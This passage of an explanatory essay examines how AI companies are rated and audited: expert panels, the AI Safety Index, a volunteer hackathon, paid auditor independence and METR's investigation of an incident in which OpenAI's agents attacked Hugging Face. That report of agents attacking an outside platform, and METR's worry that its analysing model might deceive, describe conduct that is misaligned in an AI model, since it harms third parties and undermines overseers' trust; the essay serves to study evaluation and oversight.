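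Page's other argument, made with the economist Lu Hong, has had more influence. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page simulated simple problem solvers looking for the highest of many random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver could jump ahead by any of three fixed distances and moved only when it found a higher number. When one got stuck, the next took over from the same spot. Groups of ten solvers picked at random did better on average than the ten that had performed best alone, because the best ones tended to use similar jumps and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random group will almost certainly outperform a group of the best solvers.

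The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found an error in the statement of the theorem and argued that the corrected version is trivial. The theorem assumes that whenever one solver is stuck below the best answer, some other solver can improve on it. With a large enough pool, a big random group contains every kind of solver and always finds the best answer, while the "best" group consists of copies of a single solver that sometimes fails. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, and provided no evidence about diversity among people.

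Thompson is right that the theorem establishes little, but the simulation is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended its interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). But in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result depends on the type of problem. When the numbers around the circle are less random, so that skill on one problem carries over to others, a group of the best solvers can outperform a more diverse group. Assessing AI companies is probably more like this, since someone who has caught one backdated approval will be better at catching the next.

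In the theorem about averages, diversity means a spread of numbers, and in the simulation it means different jumps around a circle. Whether a lawyer and an engineer differ in a useful way is a factual question that can't be settled by mathematics. Hong and Page's solvers also recognise a better answer as soon as they find one, whereas reviewers of a company often can't tell whose grade is better. The simulation is closer to the three people who checked Larkfield's safety committee, each of whom could take the previous person's finding further. Members of a panel that only averages letter grades don't build on one another's work this way.

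The variance formula provides a more modest case for mixing professions. If two engineers are each typically wrong by 0.6, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.52. Replacing one with a lawyer who is typically wrong by 0.8, but whose errors are unrelated to the remaining engineer's, lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.50. If the lawyer is typically wrong by 0.9, it rises to 0.54. An evaluator from another field can therefore improve a panel despite being somewhat less accurate, but will make it worse if the gap in accuracy is too large. No published study gives these error sizes and correlations for AI governance.

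### Correcting for severe and lenient experts

Political scientists have a better-developed method for combining experts' grades. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of indicators, such as the independence of their courts, and uses a statistical model to measure disagreement between the experts. Rost (2026) was the sole rater of six arrangements for governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and pointed to V-Dem as an example of what many raters make possible.

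The model treats a grade as the result of two steps. First the expert forms an impression of how independent the courts are, with some error. Then the expert compares this impression with personal thresholds for each grade. In simplified notation, expert *i* gives grade *k* when

threshold for grade *k* ≤ *bᵢ* × true level + error < threshold for grade *k* + 1

where the thresholds belong to expert *i*, and *bᵢ* represents how reliably that expert's impressions follow the true level.

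Suppose two reviewers both think Larkfield's governance deserves 70 out of 100. One gives a C for anything from 60 upwards and the other requires 75, so the first awards a C and the second a D. A plain average treats this difference in standards as disagreement about Larkfield. V-Dem's model compares all the grades from both reviewers and, because one regularly grades lower, estimates separate thresholds for each. It also gives more weight to experts with a higher *bᵢ* and reports a range of uncertainty around each estimate.

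The model needs experts who have rated some of the same things. If one expert grades only Norway and another only Brazil, a difference in their grades could come from the countries or from the experts. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate more than one country, and many to rate short descriptions of invented countries. Because these experts all read the same description, differences in their ratings show how they use the scale. The Future of Life Institute could do this with an invented company like Larkfield.

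Such an exercise would help most with comparisons between domains. Existential safety has the lowest grades in the index, and the institute calls it the industry's weakest domain. The reviewers' comments strongly support this, since they found no credible plan at any company for controlling far more powerful AI. But the reviewers for that domain may also have been the strictest graders on the panel, and a shared test case would show how strict they were.

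A small panel would give V-Dem's method little data. Three reviewers in each of six domains would produce only 162 grades for nine companies, while the method would have to estimate 12 thresholds for each reviewer on a scale from F to A+. The estimates would depend heavily on the statistician's starting assumptions, so it might be wiser to measure only each reviewer's average severity. The model also can't remove an error that the reviewers share. It estimates an expert's reliability partly from how well their ratings fit with other people's, so an expert who alone notices a real problem may lose influence.

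### Confidential grades

Outsiders can't make even the simpler correction, because the institute keeps individual grades secret. They can't calculate *s*, estimate how severe each reviewer was, or check whether one person's grades decided a company's rank.

The Future of Life Institute said in the summer 2025 edition that this secrecy was meant to ensure candid assessment. A professor who wants access to a company's models, research money from it or jobs there for her students might hesitate to put her name to an F. Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to identify and pressure its harshest reviewer.

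V-Dem generally hides its experts' names but publishes their individual ratings under code numbers, so that other researchers can check the model. The index, which names its reviewers and hides their grades, couldn't simply publish the grades under code numbers. With only seven reviewers, a reader might guess who gave which grades, especially if the grades appeared beside written comments.

The institute could still publish the number of reviewers in each domain without exposing anyone. It could also recalculate the ranking seven times, leaving out a different reviewer each time, and report which companies changed places. Publishing the range of grades for each domain would also be useful, but if only two people graded a domain, the range would reveal both grades.

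Reviewers can also compare their reasons before the grades become final. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes this as a Delphi study, in which people grade separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then revise their grades. This helps when one reviewer knows a fact that the others have missed, such as a clause in a company's bylaws. It may also pull everyone's grades towards those of the most confident speaker and so raise *r*. An organiser who kept both sets of grades could see how much they changed after the discussion and ask reviewers whether new facts were the reason.

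The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several weaknesses in its method. It says that letting experts choose their own weights is in tension with keeping grades consistent, and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. It also says that its domain on current harms probably understates them because it relies on standard tests and recorded incidents. One reviewer called that domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Yet the institute prints overall scores to two decimal places without a margin of error, so readers aren't warned that the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means much less than the 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta.

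## What happens when volunteers assess companies in a hackathon

In early 2024, about 180 people took part in a hackathon on how companies govern their AI, roughly 25 times as many as sit on the AI Safety Index's panel. Ravit Dotan of TechBetter led the event in partnership with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit with a large network of people interested in technology's effects on society, and the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded it. All Tech Is Human's February newsletter, *Livestreams, gatherings, working groups, and more!*, reports that participants met online on 31 January and 7 February.

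The organisers wanted people with varied perspectives to help develop a scoring guide. They also offered some education in AI ethics and a chance to meet others in the field. Participants could score their own employer using internal information, or any other company using public information. All Tech Is Human counted 250 registrants, 180 active participants and 54 submitted evaluations.

Neither the newsletter nor the nonprofit's summary of the event gives the participants' jobs, sectors or training, the companies they chose, or the scores. The summary leaves the detailed lessons to a separate report and adds only that the organisers used participants' work and feedback to improve the guide. In July 2024, the engineers' association IEEE-USA published a version of the guide, *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance*, by Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), with Carol Anderson,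 one of the hackathon's organisers, as an additional author.

These accounts don't include the scores, so they don't show whether any lawyers at the hackathon scored differently from the engineers. The guide is public, though, and its rules show where volunteers are likely to disagree.

### Sixty statements and three judgments

The guide is a maturity model, a kind of checklist that describes how an organisation gets better at something. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) derives it from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's framework recommends practices but offers no way to measure how closely a company follows them. Dotan and colleagues turned the practices into statements a company could make about itself, such as "We document the business value of this AI system", and sorted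 them into nine topics.

| Applies from | Topic | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Mapping impacts | 7 |
| | Documenting requirements | 3 |
| | Culture | 4 |
| Data collection and model building | Measuring risk | 13 |
| | Transparency | 4 |
| | Management plan | 4 |
| | Risk mitigation | 14 |
| Deployment | Pre-deployment checks | 1 |
| | Monitoring | 9 |

(The paper gives the total as 60, though its appendix lists 59.)

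Evaluators can score every statement or one summary sentence per topic. They can score each of a company's AI systems separately or the company as a whole. This flexibility suits a small firm that wants a quick check, but it means two volunteers who assess the same company may hand in sheets that are hard to compare.

The statements mostly concern processes. One covers whether the company evaluates if a system's deployment should proceed, but none covers who has the power to stop it, so a volunteer could complete the list without noticing that Larkfield's safety committee was only advisory. Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well and still do harm, because the model doesn't measure, for example, how fair the company's products are. They deliberately left this out so that organisations could decide what fairness means in their own setting.

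Each score from 1 to 5 comes from three judgments of low, medium or high:

- Coverage is how many of the practices within a topic the company carries out.
- Robustness, in this model, is how seriously it carries them out: whether the work is regular, systematic and adaptable, has trained staff and enough resources, and involves senior management and the main departments.
- Input diversity is how far the company draws on different people inside and outside it.

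A low counts as one point, a medium as two and a high as three.

| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

The rule pushes scores towards the middle. Of the 27 possible combinations of judgments, 13 give a 3 and only one gives a 5. Two people who chose their judgments at random would get the same score 36% of the time, compared with 20% if all five scores were equally likely. Any measure of agreement between volunteers would have to correct for chance agreement, as kappa does.

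Very different companies can also get a score of 3. One might be medium on everything, while another has thorough, well-funded tests but consults nobody outside the engineering team (high, high, low). *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), a test of how people in different roles might apply the NIST framework, avoids this problem by taking the lowest of four component scores instead of adding them up. Under that rule, good work in one area can't make up for a missing line of authority in another. But a company gets no credit for improving anything except its lowest-scoring component.

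### Larkfield from the inside and the outside

Suppose two volunteers score Larkfield on the summary sentence for measuring risk, "We measure our potential negative impacts". One is a product manager at Larkfield with access to its internal records. The other is an accountant who works elsewhere and has only Larkfield's website.

| | Product manager | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High: records show 11 of the 13 practices | Medium: public documents mention seven |
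| Robustness | Medium: staff test every release, but without a fixed budget | Low: one page of results and no sign of a routine |
| Input diversity | Medium: staff consulted customers and a disability charity | Low: a single sentence about user feedback |
| Points | 7 | 4 |
| Score | 3 | 2 |

An organiser could find out why their scores differ by showing the accountant the internal records. Suppose she then agrees with the product manager that coverage is high and robustness is medium, but still rates input diversity as low because one charity and some customers don't seem very diverse to her. Her total rises from 4 to 6, so access to the records explains two of the three points between them, and the remaining point comes from a difference in judgment.

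The final scores don't show the difference in judgment, because 6 and 7 points both give a final score of 3. An organiser who collected only the final scores would conclude that access explained the whole gap.

The reverse experiment is harder to run because the product manager can't forget what he knows about Larkfield. If the organiser asked him to use only the website, he might still fill the gaps from memory. Even the one point attributed to judgment has several possible causes. He may know that the charity's advice changed the product, be used to lower standards, or want his employer to look good.

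The guide's rules on evidence also favour insiders. Employees can cite first-hand experience, although Dotan and colleagues want evidence that other people can assess. An outsider who finds no supporting evidence is asked only to note in the comments whether evidence was missing or contradicted the statement being scored. The score has no separate value for "can't tell", so a lack of evidence could lower Larkfield's score as much as bad practice.

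Dotan and colleagues' own worked example shows how much a company's score depends on the choice of documents. They scored two companies on measuring risk, using one public document for each. OpenAI's was a 1,200-word statement from April 2023 that covered few of the listed risks and barely described the company's procedures. It received three low ratings and a score of 1. Duolingo's 18-page set of standards for its English test was rated high for coverage, medium for robustness and low for input diversity, giving it a score of 3.

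By December 2023, OpenAI had also published a 27-page framework on catastrophic risks. Dotan and colleagues thought it suggested highly robust plans, but only for that kind of risk, and they left it out of the score. A volunteer who searched for an hour might well have found and counted it. The comparison is also uneven because Duolingo's standards cover one product, while OpenAI's statement describes its general approach to safety.

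### Variation, and the people who have to compare companies

Dotan and colleagues expected their guidelines to produce "vast variations in evaluator behaviors". Volunteers might disagree about what counts as evidence, or accept the same evidence and draw different conclusions from it. The paper's appendix adds to the confusion by describing the final score as a four-point scale of agreement, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. On that scale a 3 means "somewhat agree", which is more favorable than the midpoint of a five-point scale.

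They were not very troubled by this, because they saw scoring a company's responsibility as inherently subjective and considered that "a feature, not a bug". They wanted evaluators to give reasons that would help a company improve, and a number alone helps little. If the product manager gives Larkfield's input diversity a medium and the accountant gives it a low, Larkfield can learn from their comments that it should consult more people, whichever mark is right.

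Differences in how strictly volunteers score could mislead an investor choosing between Larkfield and a competitor. If a lenient volunteer gives Larkfield a 3 and a strict one gives the competitor a 2, the competitor may still be the better company. The investor could read both volunteers' reasons and apply her own standard, but doing this for fifty companies would be laborious. All Tech Is Human nevertheless lists investors, buyers and consumers among the model's intended users. They can use it to prepare questions for a company, but scores from different volunteers aren't a reliable basis for ranking companies.

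A regulator would have even more trouble, because it has to treat similar companies alike. A company penalized for scoring 2 could point to a competitor that got a 3 on the same evidence. Dotan and colleagues also argue that companies have less reason to game a voluntary framework, but that argument would no longer apply if a low score had legal consequences.

Companies are easier to compare when assessors follow a more rigid guide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) applies the same weighted criteria to five companies. Decision-making, for example, has four criteria, each worth a quarter of the score, including whether the company has set procedures for go/no-go decisions. Anthropic's four marks (25%, 0%, 75% and 75%) average 44%, and OpenAI's (10%, 0%, 50% and 50%) average 28%. An investor can check these averages but still has to trust the assessor's opinion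 of the go/no-go procedures.

### Who takes part and who finishes

Volunteers for an AI ethics event are unlikely to resemble auditors or the public. All Tech Is Human's newsletter also describes nearly 1,000 applications to its mentoring programme, mostly from people who wanted to move into responsible technology work. If the hackathon drew on the same community, many participants may have been hoping to change careers. They would have had reason to want the practice, since employers ask for at least five years' experience in 90% of the responsible-AI vacancies described in All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI*. Such participants may be diligent, but they may also hesitate to give a low score to a company they would like to work for.

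The newsletter calls the hackathon "curated", so the organisers may have selected some of the participants themselves. It doesn't explain how.

The number of people who gave up is also unclear. If each evaluation came from one person, 126 of the 180 active participants submitted nothing. If people worked in teams averaging 3.3 members, the 54 evaluations could account for everyone. The share of active participants who finished could therefore be anything from 30% to 100%.

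Dropout could distort the average score if some companies are harder to assess than others. Suppose 20 volunteers choose companies that deserve a 4 and publish a lot, and another 20 choose companies that deserve a 2 and publish very little. If 15 of the first group finish but only 5 of the second, and all of them score accurately, the submitted scores average 3.5, while the average for all the chosen companies is 3.

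When an engineer and a lawyer work as a team, they submit one score, which may be a compromise or may be the engineer's alone. Unless the organisers also keep each member's first answer, they can't tell from that score how profession affects judgement. They also have only 54 scores, so they would be wrong to treat the result as the view of 180 independent people.

Employees who score their own employer are also a selected group. Someone at a company that takes AI ethics seriously may be more likely to hear about a hackathon and get permission to attend, but a frustrated employee may join because his company does so little. Employees also tend to know their own department best. Larkfield's product manager, for example, has probably seen dozens of test reports but never any board minutes.

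Prizes could make any of this worse, depending on what they reward. Neither the newsletter nor the summary mentions prizes at the 2024 hackathon. The form for TechBetter's *Responsible AI Governance Workshop*, a separate event that used a version of the same framework, offers prizes for the best answers to its open questions. The judges consider how clear and detailed the answers are and how well the reasoning supports the score. The score itself doesn't affect who wins, so the prizes give participants no reason to inflate or lower it.

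This is a sensible rule, though it still favours people who write well and insiders with more details to give. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* guards against part of this problem by instructing its scorer, an AI model, not to reward polish, length or confidence.

### A hackathon that could detect an effect of background

The workshop form already has most of what a better experiment would need. Before participants assess their own products or suppliers, they all assess the same invented company, an airline that has added another firm's chatbot to its website. As with V-Dem's invented countries, differences between the answers come from the people giving them. But every personal field on the form except the email address is optional, so the organisers may not know which answers came from lawyers.

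A hackathon with 180 participants would be large enough to look for an effect of profession. Suppose 60 lawyers, 60 engineers and 60 accountants each score Larkfield alone, from the same file, with a standard deviation of one point within each profession. The standard error of the difference between two professions' averages would be √(1/60 + 1/60), or 0.18. If lawyers' true average were half a point lower than engineers', a conventional statistical test would detect the difference nearly 80% of the time. With only 54 people, 18 from each profession, the standard error would be 0.33, and the test would miss the difference about two-thirds of the time.

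The organiser could also randomly give half of each profession the public file and the other half the internal records. Comparing the halves would show the effect of access and whether it was larger for some professions. For example, accountants might gain more than engineers from a set of approval records. Participants should submit their three judgments as well as the final score, because the final score alone would have hidden the accountant's disagreement about input diversity.

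Organisers cannot randomly assign people to professions. Lawyers who attend an AI ethics event may be younger than other lawyers, or more worried about AI, so the organiser would need to ask participants about their experience and opinions to account for these differences.

### Volunteers who test products

Researchers know more about how amateurs perform when they test AI systems. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied 71 students from one course at an American university. The students' fields ranged from computer science and design to public policy and business, and most had never tried to make an AI system misbehave. In class, they had two 12-minute sessions to find faults in a shopping chatbot, such as dangerous advice or invented product details. They worked unaided in one session, and in the other they had help from AI agents that suggested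 messages to send, pointed out possible faults and drafted the reports. About half had the AI help first.

On average, 4.0% of a student's attempts succeeded without help and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help and six did worse. The other 35 found nothing in either session.

Half the students found nothing, but luck could explain most of those results because each student made only about four attempts per session. If all 71 had been equally skilled and had succeeded at the overall rates of 4.4% without help and 16.5% with it, about 28 would still have found nothing. Some students were probably better than others, but Park and colleagues don't break down their main results by academic subject, so the study doesn't show whether the computer scientists outperformed the business students.

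Twenty-one students ignored the suggested messages, 33 sent only those, and 17 mixed them with their own. The students mostly deferred to the AI when judging the chatbot's replies. The AI reported a fault in 275 of 310 exchanges, although the study counted only 51 as successful attacks. The students recorded the same type of fault as the AI in 264 of those 275 exchanges, and they submitted 150 of its 160 draft reports unedited. Volunteers who used such a tool to assess companies would risk repeating its errors.

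Differences between participants do less harm when they test a chatbot than when they score companies. If one student gets the chatbot to recommend a dangerous supplement, the other 70 failures don't cancel the discovery, and an engineer can check it by sending the same message again. The class could therefore pool its findings. Even without AI help, the students together tried every type of attack on the researchers' list, although the average student tried only 2.5. Volunteers who score Larkfield can also pool documents, but not opinions, because if one gives the company a 2 and the others give it a 3, they have no similar way to check who is right.

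Some evidence suggests that testers' backgrounds also affect what they notice. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people aged 18 to 80 to look for harmful biases in an AI image generator. One had more to say about images of places they had lived, and another found biases easier to spot in images of familiar occupations. But only one of the 11 drew on personal experience without being told to. An organiser who recruits a nurse, a lawyer and a programmer for their different perspectives may have to ask each what their work has taught them to look for.

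## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends on more than who paid for the assessment. Evaluators may also have ties to a company through past or future jobs, their need for access to it, or a cause they campaign for. A volunteer who hopes to work for the company she is scoring, for example, has a reason to be kind to it even though nobody pays her.

| Tie | Hard case | How it might affect the verdict |
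|---|---|---|
| Money | An auditor whom the company pays | The auditor goes easy on the company to keep its custom |
| Employment | A former AI laboratory engineer | She favours old colleagues, protects the value of her shares or settles a score |
| Access | A non-profit that needs to test models before release | It softens its criticism so that the company will invite it back |
| Cause | A campaign group that publishes ratings | It marks companies down for disagreeing with it, or marks an ally up |

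A company's own staff have the first three ties at once. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessors to complement internal teams, for example by rerunning some of the teams' tests or questioning the reasoning behind a release. Brundage and colleagues also see audits as a complement to internal safety work, but point out that developers heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. An outsider can't make up for an internal team's weaknesses if the company decides which ones she may examine.

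### Paid auditors in Gujarat

Larkfield chooses its audit firm, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the firm again. This can put pressure on the auditor even if nobody offers her a bribe, because she can see that a harsh report might lose her firm Larkfield's business.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

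The audit system had strong formal safeguards. Each team had four members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

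The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of the plants, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
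- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants combined.

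| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the re-checks.

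Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system. This makes it unlikely that the reforms had simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top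 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11.

### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say which one made the auditors more truthful. Testing each change separately would have split the plants into groups too small for useful estimates.

The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Auditors who were paid more without re-checks could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. If they were re-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still have brought them business. If they were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not have afforded to take the measurements.

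The bonus probably had some effect of its own, because the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants when accuracy began to affect pay. This evidence is weaker than the main result, since every auditor in the scheme became eligible for the bonus at the same time and the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year. Extra income can't be the whole explanation, because audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money yet still reported differently at the plants that hired them directly.

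A similar scheme for AI companies wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. If a months-long audit costs $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, auditing nine developers once a year would require a $9 million pool. The scheme would be much harder to run, though.

In Gujarat, an engineering college could repeat a measurement at the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure whether Larkfield's board takes risk seriously. A second team could re-check narrower findings, such as the date the safety committee approved each release, and an organiser could tie the auditor's pay to the results of those checks. The auditor might then check dates very carefully and neglect the board's attitude to risk.

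A shortage of qualified auditors is also a problem. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three firms were able to audit a frontier developer, each would know it would probably get the same clients again, even if assignments were random. Auditors also need time to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated clients, but a longer assignment gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the client.

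Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned, and had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. But an honest report on Larkfield might only embarrass the company, in which case more truthful auditors wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

Finally, many auditors in Gujarat were making up numbers that they could have measured. An auditor of an AI company is more likely to make errors of judgement, such as accepting a narrow definition of "release" or calling a lapse minor, and she may not notice that she is favouring her client. Max Bazerman and co-authors, whom Duflo's team cite, think it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment suggests that better incentives can greatly reduce deliberate falsehood, but it provides much less evidence about unconscious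 bias.

### Ways to pay AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues would ban payment that depends on the result of an audit, but they don't think a ban is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They want urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them directly dependent on the company they audit, and they want to see progress by the end of 2026.

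They propose restrictions on auditors whom companies do pay. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting, since a firm that hopes to sell Larkfield advice has a second reason to please it. Public registers should list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

An audit firm should also avoid getting a large share of its income from one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors may need a higher limit. A firm that audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so a firm that audited all of them would still exceed the 10% limit. It could comply by also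 auditing banks or hospitals that use AI, but it would need to hire people with different skills.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out these audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. But their proposals on pay would restrict their own employers, so this part of the paper is easier to trust than its case for more audits.

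### What companies say about evaluators' ties

Some evaluators protect their independence by refusing fees from the developers they assess. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that its standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment, though it accepts free credits for running the developer's models. The British and American government institutes have public funding. Other evaluators accept fees, and readers of their findings would want to know how much the evaluators depend on that income.

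In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added questions about evaluator independence to the survey behind its index. It asked whether, before releasing its leading model, a company had commissioned tests for dangerous capabilities from outside organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company (Question 17). It also asked how independent each organisation was, including whether it depended commercially on the company (Question 18). The institute wanted to record all outside testing and judge the testers' independence separately.

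OpenAI gave the fullest answer, which took the form of three lists:

| Outside evaluator | No financial ties | No governance ties | No material commercial dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Apollo Research | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
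| Irregular, a security company | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| SecureBio | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

OpenAI said that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the findings. It also gives them free credits, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive because the assessors mainly use them for the tests. OpenAI didn't say how large the fees are, so a reader can't tell whether it provides 2% of Apollo Research's income or half of it.

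Google DeepMind answered more generally, saying that it pays evaluators, checks their independence before hiring them, and has measures to stop payment from depending on their conclusions. It didn't describe its ties to each of the testers it named.

Anthropic and Meta named testers but didn't specify their ties to them. Meta named eight organisations, including Scale AI, in which it had bought a 49% stake in 2025. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no such tests, and the other four companies in the index didn't return the survey.

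OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all name Apollo Research in their answers. Having three clients makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. It gives less protection against losing business across the industry, since a developer that reads a scathing report about a competitor may hire someone else.

### Former laboratory staff

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company for an audit firm, and six months later the firm asks her to lead an audit of her former employer. She knows where the company keeps its test records and which approvals are a formality. But she still owns shares in the company, has friends on the product team and helped design the release procedure she would be judging. She may also want her old job back if the audit firm doesn't work out. These ties could make her too lenient, but she could be too harsh if she left after an argument with her manager.

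These problems need different remedies. She can sell the shares, if there is a market for them, and a colleague can assess the release procedure. A cooling-off period, a fixed interval before someone who leaves a company may audit it, is meant to let friendships and grievances fade. Brundage and colleagues also want an interval before a company may hire its former auditor. If Larkfield can't hire its auditor straight after the audit, she has less reason to use the audit to win a job there.

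But an engineer's knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly. After two years away from Larkfield, she might be impartial but no longer recognise the systems. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, provided someone else leads the audit and the report discloses the exception. The engineer could then explain how Larkfield's test records work without deciding whether its tests were good enough. This arrangement works less well when former employees hold private-company shares that they may be unable to sell at short notice.

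### An evaluator that needs access

METR takes no fees, but it depends on developers for access, which donors can't buy. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Any of the four companies could refuse to give METR that access for a future report.

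METR has been unusually open about how this dependence works. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI then brought in METR to study the agents' behaviour. METR published the terms of that work with its findings in August.

| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI |
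| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free credits |
| Questions | Seven, one of which OpenAI had asked METR to add |
| Outside the scope | How well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs |
| Access given | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, over 70,000 of their messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
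| Access not given | The main model involved, and direct use of OpenAI's data systems |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work |

This was generous access by current standards. OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to answer questions about the data and run more experiments, then to supply a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because it had locked the model away after the incident.

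METR's limited scope allowed it to describe what the agents had done, but a customer who wanted to know whether OpenAI had been careless would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI. METR's main research tool was also an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use the model to read much of them, even though some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. METR warned that it couldn't rule out deception in the model's analysis.

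METR had some protection against misleading cuts because it could say publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had not. A company has less to gain from hiding an embarrassing fact if readers will be told that something is missing. But this works only if the evaluator is willing to annoy the company. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with developers and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It said these considerations had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It also said it had changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

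METR's admission that it was under pressure makes its report more credible, because few evaluators disclose this. It also gives readers reason to be more cautious about the report's praise for OpenAI than about its findings of fact. METR may have been right to call the exercise an excellent precedent, but it had a reason to say so even if it was wrong.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator to have editorial independence and the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. METR also wants more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposed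 that outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data.

Evaluators can get better terms without a law. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report and let it decide which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but the companies had no editorial control. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that guarantee a minimum of access, independence and reporting, so that a company can't shop around for the most accommodating evaluator. They would also let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. A company could still correct factual errors, but the auditor would document the company's comments, and an independent mediator would settle disputes about access.

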